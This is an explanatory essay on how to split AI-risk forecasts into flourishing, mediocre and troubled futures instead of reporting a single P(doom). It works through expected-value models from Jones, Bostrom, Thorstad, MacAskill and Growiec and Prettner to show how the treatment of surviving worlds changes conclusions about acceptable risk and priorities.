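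Newer evidence supports them on track records. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The superforecasters had also given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Taking the median of many people's forecasts did improve accuracy considerably, but no one has been able to check this beyond short-run questions.

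The objection is stronger against Dana's split than against her headline estimate. She made one judgement to reach the 10% and twelve to fill in the whole table: one for catastrophe, three for the sizes of the routes and eight for the shares within them. Nobody has observed a flourishing future in her sense, and nobody will be able to check for one even in 2100.

Two parts of the objection are weaker here, though. Troubled outcomes resemble past events, such as dictatorships and industrial disasters, so history gives some idea of how often countries recover from them. The categories in the remainder also aren't rare events. If the true figure were 20% and somebody kept saying 34%, about ninety comparable cases would probably be enough to expose the error, but there is only one long-run future to check. Because of the historical record, Dana's numbers for troubled outcomes have better support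 than her numbers for flourishing.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) questions whether a probability is the right thing to ask for. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible sides suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But of the six sides, only one definitely has a star, two definitely don't, and three are unknown.

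Lohn suggests dividing an expert's view in the same way, into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Dana's 10% could then mean either 10%, 90% and 0% or 1%, 9% and 90%, because his method calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone, and 1 is 10% of 1 + 9. In the second case, she has little evidence that the world will avoid catastrophe, and most of what her table divides up is ignorance. Lohn accepts that these numbers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that different ways of combining experts' answers can give strange and conflicting results.

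### Why silence also assumes something

Supporters of a split can reply that people who refuse to state one still act as if they had one. Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. One lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% without changing the mix of outcomes among surviving worlds. The other leaves the chance of catastrophe at 10% but raises the share of surviving worlds that flourish by half a percentage point.

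If the funder cares only about flourishing, the choice depends on *F*, the share of surviving worlds that flourish. The first project adds 0.01 × *F* to the probability of flourishing, and the second adds 0.005 × 0.90, or 0.0045. The first is better only if *F* is above 45%, so a funder who picks it without thinking about the remainder is acting as if *F* is that high. Dana's split gives only 22%, and her more optimistic colleague's gives 37%.

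Critics of probability estimates also make assumptions about the remainder. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI develops like earlier technologies, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophe. They are judging which problems are likely, but without giving percentages. In 2024 they also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if forecasts are so unreliable, they couldn't be confident in that prediction either.

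The funder's choice shows at most that *F* is above 45%, which is much less than a full split. It may not even show that, because someone who has to choose may pick a project without believing anything definite about *F*. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) challenges the assumption that we should always be able to say which of two outcomes is more likely. Some choices also don't depend on the split. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers because they expect these to help however AI turns out.

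A precise split can also do more harm than leaving the remainder unstated. Readers who see only "10% catastrophe" may at least realise that nobody has described the other 90%, but if they see "45.75% mediocre" they may think somebody has measured it. The decimals come entirely from multiplying rounded guesses. Clifton makes the same point in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* with the example of a friend who, asked about the chance of rain tomorrow, answers 0.50496847.

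*My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports an estimate that had been 3.38% a year earlier. Some of the fivefold rise came from new views about AI, but more fundamentally, the author had decided that the earlier method of adjusting for bias was completely wrong. The two decimal places gave readers no hint that the estimate could change so much. Christiano's warning to treat his own estimates as having half a significant figure was much more useful.

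Experiments suggest that precise numbers may mislead the people who produce them more than those who read them. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who read numerical probabilities instead of verbal ones were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when participants made their own estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were already poor forecasters. The readers' caution may not carry over to a number that people quote for years without the reasoning behind it.

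Dana's split is reliable enough to help her decide what to study next, but not to justify restricting what other people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they think governments owe the public a better justification. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they add that restrictions aimed at harms that haven't yet happened need an especially strong justification.

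### A short reporting form

A careful forecaster can publish a split with its assumptions attached, so that readers can see which parts are guesses. Dana's would look like this:

| Question | Dana's answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| What event, and by when? | Human extinction from any cause, or AI takeover, by 2100 |
| What do you assume people will do? | Keep up about today's level of safety work and regulation |
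| How likely is it? | About 10%, but 3% or 30% wouldn't be unreasonable |
| How do the other worlds get to the deadline? | About 15% without transformative AI, 40% with safe AI and shared power, 15% with safe AI and power held by a few, 30% after contained failures |
| How do those worlds turn out? | Flourishing 5–40%, mediocre 35–65%, troubled 15–40% |
| What counts as flourishing? | More than half the attainable value; unsure how much of that needs other galaxies |
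| Which judgement matters most? | How good a world with safe, shared AI would be. If 5% of those worlds flourish, 8% of all surviving worlds do; if 80% do, 37% do |
| How strong is the evidence? | Some for troubled outcomes, from history; very little for flourishing |
| What would change your mind? | Leaders regularly accepting AI advice that costs them power, or failing to repair the damage from a major AI failure |

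The question about what people will do reflects the point Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, makes in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that estimates of doom should depend on what action people take. He also says that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, and asking about routes reveals those differences. The question about evidence adapts Lohn's advice to ask experts how strong the evidence for an outcome is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is.

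Dana can also write "don't know". If she has no idea how often worlds with safe, shared AI flourish, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%, but her other numbers would still imply that between 6% and 45% of the worlds without catastrophe flourish.

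## What goes wrong when the remainder is read as near-utopia

Whether a risky technology is worth developing depends on what people could gain from it as well as on what they could lose. Give today's world a score of 0, catastrophe −100 and near-utopia +100, and suppose that advanced AI leads to one of the last two. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the gamble breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

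(1 − p) × 100 = p × 100, so p = 50%

Somebody who reads the remainder as near-utopia should therefore accept any risk of catastrophe below 50%. Now suppose that the worlds without catastrophe divide as they do in Dana's invented split, with 21.7% flourishing, 50.8% mediocre and 27.5% troubled. If a mediocre world scores +20 and a troubled one −30, the average is much lower:

0.217 × 100 + 0.508 × 20 + 0.275 × (−30) ≈ 23.6

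The gamble then breaks even when (1 − p) × 23.6 = p × 100, which puts *p* at about 19%.

For any estimate of catastrophe between 19% and 50%, the gamble's expected value is positive if every other outcome is near-utopia, but negative with Dana's split. At Amodei's 25%, it falls from +50 points to −7. At Dana's own 10%, it stays positive but falls from +80 points to +11.

The scores are as invented as the shares, and they affect the result just as much. Someone who thinks a comfortable world is already very good might give mediocre outcomes +60, raising the break-even point to just over 30%. Someone who scores catastrophe at −1,000 instead of −100 would accept a risk of only 9% for near-utopia and 2% for Dana's mixture. Scoring today's world at 0 also assumes that doing without advanced AI is safe. If other dangers lower that score to −5, the break-even point for Dana's mixture rises from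 19% to 23%.

### What published models assume about success

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks how large a one-off risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI's benefits. In his model, AI turns out well in every world where humanity survives. Consumption either grows by 10% a year instead of 2% or, in what he calls a singularity, becomes infinite at once. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

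Jones starts from the value Americans put on staying alive. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 2, the value of a year of life is:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year is worth 6 now, and even infinite consumption would not raise that above 7. The table gives the highest extinction risk that is acceptable under Jones's calculation.

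| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones favours the lower rows because a coefficient of 1 or less implies that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. In those rows, longer lives matter far more than wealth, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra wealth and directly offset the lives at risk. He chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he reasons that an AI capable of producing it would surely find cures too.

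His cut-offs drop sharply if some surviving worlds are no better than today's course. With a coefficient of 2, today's course has a discounted value of 325 units per person over all future years, and success with longer lives has a value of 458, so the cut-off is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. If only 21.7% of surviving worlds succeed and the others continue on today's course, the average surviving world is worth about 354, and the cut-off falls to about 8%.

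A mediocre future could still have excellent medicine. If AI halves the death rate but growth stays at 2%, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 26%, close to the 29% for complete success. People might therefore get most of the benefits Jones counts even in a world that achieves almost none of what Forethought thinks is attainable.

Jones didn't set out to say whether society should stop AI, and he lists among his omissions the possibility that waiting or spending more on safety would lower the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

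*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes success even more favorably. In its best outcome, called cornucopia, an AI system takes over the important decisions but shares human goals. The system corrects itself as people learn more about what they want, and the risk of extinction is permanently zero. The economy grows by 5% to 40% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover.

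They ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for this. With 30% growth and future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the answer is 45% if the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about one in 87,000 if it is 2. (They write 0.0028% for the middle figure, but their calculation gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) They prefer coefficients above 1 because most studies of behavior find values in that range. They don't include the longer lives that greatly raise Jones's cut-offs.

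Growiec and Prettner argue for caution, but their optimistic picture of success understates the case for it. Including mediocre and troubled outcomes would lower the acceptable risk further. They also concede that an AI ruler with broadly good aims could treat many people badly. It might maximise total consumption regardless of who gets it, or keep the population small to raise the average.

An optimistic picture of success supports the opposite conclusion in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately,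 instead of never, raises life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33.3%. If those lives were also twice as good as today's, it would be 66.7%.

A mixed remainder changes Bostrom's result much less than Jones's. Suppose 21.7% of surviving worlds offer 1,400 years and the others leave people with their usual 40. The average is then about 335 years, and the cut-off is still 88%. It stays high because every extra year counts equally, so a small chance of a very long life outweighs the many worlds in which people gain nothing.

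The result is more fragile if some of those long lives are bad. Bostrom gives life a positive quality both before and after superintelligence, which excludes lives worse than no life. But a regime that can stop ageing can also keep its victims alive. If people in the 27.5% of troubled worlds also live 1,400 years, and each of those years cancels out half a good year, the average drops to about 132 good years and the cut-off to 70%, with the mediocre half still at 40 years. If each bad year cancelled out a whole good year, the average would be negative, and launching would be a mistake even with no risk of extinction.

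The quality of life after success also affects how long Bostrom would wait. In one example, the starting risk is 20%, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the discount rate is 3%. The best delay is then 2.6 years if life after superintelligence is as good as life now, but zero if it is twice as good. In his more detailed models, he often recommends moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it.

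The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper said it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that counting only existing people may not be the right view overall but could be part of it. Bostrom says the calculations don't imply particular policies, and he leaves aside future generations and most questions about who would share the benefits. Anyone who counts future generations would need a separate argument before accepting a probability of doom anywhere near 97%.

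### Effort goes to the wrong place

Reading the remainder as near-utopia also suggests that preventing catastrophe is the only way to improve the long-run future. If every future without a catastrophe is already nearly perfect, nobody can do much to make it better.

MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, shows what this leaves out with a model that has two factors. *S* is the probability that humanity survives this century without losing practically all of the future's value. *F* is the average value of the future if humanity does survive, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly their product:

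value = S × F

If survival is at 80% and flourishing at 10%, which MacAskill says is close to his own view, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising survival to 100% would add 2 percentage points, while raising flourishing to 100% would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk to survival.

Near-utopia reverses these priorities. If flourishing is at 95%, perfect survival gains 19 points and perfect flourishing gains only 4.

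Raising flourishing to 100% gains S × (1 − F), and raising survival to 100% gains F × (1 − S), so the larger gain comes from raising whichever factor is lower. Someone who gives survival a 20% chance and expects survivors to achieve half the attainable value would gain 40 points from perfect survival and 10 from perfect flourishing. MacAskill's argument therefore appeals most to people who are fairly hopeful about survival and doubtful about what comes after it.

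These are the gains from closing each gap completely, which no funder can do. Suppose a grant could close either 1% of the survival gap or 0.02% of the flourishing gap. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, spending it on survival would gain 0.02 points, and spending it on flourishing would gain about 0.014. Flourishing would be the better choice only if the share of its gap that the grant could close were more than one thirty-sixth of the share it could close for survival.

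That might be too much to expect. MacAskill calls tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring, the strongest argument against his view. He guesses that flourishing is between 10 and 100 times less tractable than survival, for several reasons:

- Most people want to survive, but few care how a later civilisation uses distant galaxies. Going by the value the US government puts on a life, MacAskill calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points.
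- Some improvements would cost people alive now. They might refuse rights to AI systems out of self-interest, even if granting those rights were correct.
- One company or country can fund alignment research or stockpile protective equipment by itself, while rules for space or for AI rights usually need many governments to agree.
- Some of the problems arise only after AI has become very powerful. Early work on them may turn out to be irrelevant, or may not pay off before superintelligence arrives.

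He also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, which would roughly cancel the difference in tractability, so he concludes that the two deserve comparable priority. He says that a decade ago he was very sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, but researchers have since made progress, partly by working on small versions of the problem. People could approach flourishing in the same way. For instance, deciding who may mine asteroids could set precedents for dividing much larger resources later.

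The precedent is encouraging, but it took years, and the factors of 10 to 100 are guesses. They are a much stronger reason to spend some resources on finding out what works than to move most safety researchers to other problems.

### Survival looks too valuable if the danger continues

People who picture near-utopia usually assume, without saying so, that humanity will be safe once it arrives. If the danger continues, survivors may enjoy it only briefly.

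David Thorstad examines the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century humanity lives through has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. Let *V* be the value of humanity's prospects now. If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* and then faces exactly the same prospects again:

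V = (1 − r) × (v + V), so V = v × (1 − r) / r

Getting through this century is therefore worth v + V, which equals v/r. Removing this century's risk, while leaving later risks as they are, raises the chance of getting through by *r*. The gain is:

r × v/r = v

The two *r*'s cancel, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk was large or small.

| Risk per century | Value of the future now | Value with this century's risk removed | Gain |
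|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 5 centuries | 1 century |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 50 centuries | 1 century |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 1 century |

By contrast, somebody who imagines survivors enjoying a thousand safe centuries would value removing a 20% risk at 200 centuries.

Pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it by a fixed amount, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains. Removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20% per century, but half a century if it is 2%.

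Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times the first, removing this century's risk gains the present century's value divided by the risk per century. At a 20% risk, that is five times the present century's value. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 45 times that value. Both gains are much larger than one century's value, but still tiny compared with the value of the billions of years that people often have in mind. If value stays constant, cutting the risk in every century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, gains only about half a century's value.

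The main reply is that risk may fall sharply. Many people who worry about existential risk think humanity is in a "time of perils", when it has dangerous technology but hasn't yet learned to manage it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected 1,000 more centuries, so removing the 20% risk gains 200. The gain depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before it falls, removing this century's risk gains only about 28.

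*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the reasons for expecting existential risk to fall are too weak unless they appeal to AI. The idea is easier to defend with AI, which Bostrom suggests could, if superintelligent and aligned, help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. But a world that narrowly contained an AI disaster, or gave up on advanced AI, may lack this protection, so the value of survival depends on what the surviving worlds are like.

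Survival can be very valuable even if most surviving worlds never become safe. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% per century in 21.7% of them and stays at 20% forever in the others. The average value of getting through this century is then about 221 centuries, and removing this century's 20% risk gains about 44 centuries. Nearly all of that gain comes from the minority of worlds that become safe.

Even a low risk adds up over a very long time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years, which leaves less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years. In reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to consider survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. If he is right, the constant-risk model is too confident that we won't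 last that long. Thorstad's result is still useful because it shows that anyone who claims survival has astronomical value needs to explain why the danger should end.

### Rescued worlds may be worse than the average survivor

Safety work adds to the remainder by preventing catastrophe in some possible worlds. Those worlds may not turn out well, even if the typical surviving world does.

Trammell (2018) points out in *Which World Gets Saved* that when we prevent a catastrophe, we learn something about the world in which it nearly happened. If diplomats stop a nuclear war that was about to break out, they live in a world that was prone to nuclear war. That world may have other violent tendencies, which would make its long-run future worse than average.

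MacAskill illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe, and its future is worth 19% of the best feasible one if it survives. A badly run world has a 38% risk, and its future is worth 1% if it survives. Overall, the risk is 20% and the average future, ignoring catastrophe, is worth 10%.

Now imagine that somebody prevents a catastrophe that would certainly have happened otherwise. Of the 20 percentage points of risk, 19 come from the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that the rescued world is badly run. Its expected value is:

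0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Rescued worlds average about 1.9%, roughly a fifth of the 10% average. Worlds that would have survived anyway average about 12%, over six times as much, because more of them are well run. Removing the whole 20% risk therefore gains 0.38 points, rather than the 2 points it would gain if each rescued world were worth 10%.

The size of the correction depends on what causes the catastrophe. An asteroid is as likely to threaten a well-run world as a badly run one, so deflecting it reveals little about how people govern themselves. War and reckless AI development are more likely under bad government.

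MacAskill also describes a possible correlation in the other direction. A given amount of computing power might support far more intelligence than anyone realises. AI systems would then become dangerous more quickly, which raises the risk of takeover, but a civilisation that survived could also achieve more with the same resources, so rescued worlds would be unusually valuable. He finds this argument weaker than Trammell's but accepts that the matter is debatable.

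### Other dangers drop out of view

A reader who expects either AI catastrophe or near-utopia has little reason to think about pandemics or nuclear war, because on that view AI will either kill everyone first or solve those problems.

Some of the models encourage this habit. Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia has no extinction risk from any cause, although they explain in a footnote that they only set other risks aside. A constant risk of 0.1% a year from all other causes would limit humanity's expected future to about 1,000 years, however well AI turned out. Growiec and Prettner also cite forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for only about 3 percentage points of that.

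AI could make these dangers worse before it reduces them. Bostrom lists several ways systems just short of superintelligence might do this, such as helping more people produce lethal bioweapons or raising the stakes between rival powers until they go to war. If death rates change dramatically around that time, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, because new medicines need long trials. He treats this as a reason to keep any pause short, but it is also a reason to reduce the other dangers directly.

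The all-or-nothing view can greatly undervalue such work. Suppose a new system for detecting pandemics would last 50 years, and transformative AI is due in five. A reader who expects either ruin or rescue at that point counts only five years of benefit. But Dana's split puts 40% of the total probability on worlds that never build transformative AI or that have only serious failures. If pandemics remain a threat in those worlds for the other 45 years, the system provides another 0.40 × 45 = 18 years of expected benefit. That brings the total to 23 years, more than four times the first estimate.

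Some of these dangers may persist even in worlds where AI is safe, since an obedient AI system can help a government develop a weapon as readily as a vaccine. But if rapid medical progress seems likely in most worlds where humanity survives, money for a very slow vaccine programme might do more good elsewhere. Projects that work soon and depend little on later technology, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, have the strongest case however the probability is divided among outcomes.

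### Equal headline numbers pass for agreement

Growiec and Prettner show that two people who both put doom at 20% may agree on little else about AI. Their calculation combines four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned from the start, and that a system with good aims later goes wrong and can't be corrected. Either of the last two failures can lead to doom. If transformative AI never arrives, life goes on much as before, and if it arrives but doesn't take over, the economy grows faster without exploding.

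The sample probabilities attached to well-known people's published estimates are illustrations, not those people's views. The outcomes in the table follow from three sets of these probabilities.

| Scenario | Doom | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, no takeover | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% |
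| "Grok Will Know Better" | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% |

The probabilities of doom in the first two rows differ by less than one percentage point. But someone who believed the first row would mostly expect a world without transformative AI, while someone who believed the second would expect people to run the world with AI's help. Someone who believed the third would expect a benevolent AI system to be in charge.

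These differences lead to different decisions under the scores from the opening example, which are +100 for cornucopia, +20 for AI without a takeover, 0 for no transformative AI and −100 for doom. The first scenario is worth −7.5 on average and the second +5, so only someone who expects the first should prefer today's world to the future they expect. The third scenario is worth about +54. Most of the gap between the second and third comes from their remainders, since their doom estimates differ by only 4.3 points.

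People who fully accept the third row might still disagree about its value. Growiec and Prettner's takeovers include cases where people voluntarily hand decisions to AI because it is more efficient or because competitors have done so. Someone who thinks humans should keep control would not score such a world at +100, however rich it was.

### When the shortcut does no harm

Treating the remainder as near-utopia leaves some decisions unchanged. If two projects prevent the same kind of catastrophe in the same kinds of worlds, the value of a rescued world scales both benefits equally. A project that removes two percentage points of risk is then twice as good as one that removes one, whether the rescued worlds are wonderful or mediocre, as long as they are better than the catastrophe.

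The shortcut is also harmless when an estimate is far enough from the break-even point. With the scores used above, a 1% risk is below that point and a 60% risk is above it under both readings. The shortcut doesn't affect a case like Gowers's either, which counts only the lives saved.

The all-or-nothing view might be right. If aligned superintelligence reliably leads to a near-best future, most of the probability outside catastrophe belongs at +100, and the 50% break-even point follows from the scores. The arguments for a narrow target make this view doubtful but don't refute it.

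### Treating every imperfect future as a failure

A reader who accepts those arguments can make the opposite mistake and count mediocre worlds as catastrophes. Dana would then have to report an 80.5% chance of doom, mostly made up of worlds where people survive, often in more comfort than today.

If mediocre and troubled worlds all score −100, the same as catastrophe, the average of Dana's remainder falls from +23.6 to −56.6, and no gamble on AI is worth taking, even with no risk of catastrophe. With the original scores, safety work that turns a catastrophe into an average surviving world gains about 124 points. A reader who treats the remainder as near-utopia overstates this gain at 200, and a reader who counts only flourishing understates it at about 43.

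People in a mediocre world might live for centuries in good health. They would have a lot to lose in a catastrophe, and perhaps time to improve their world.
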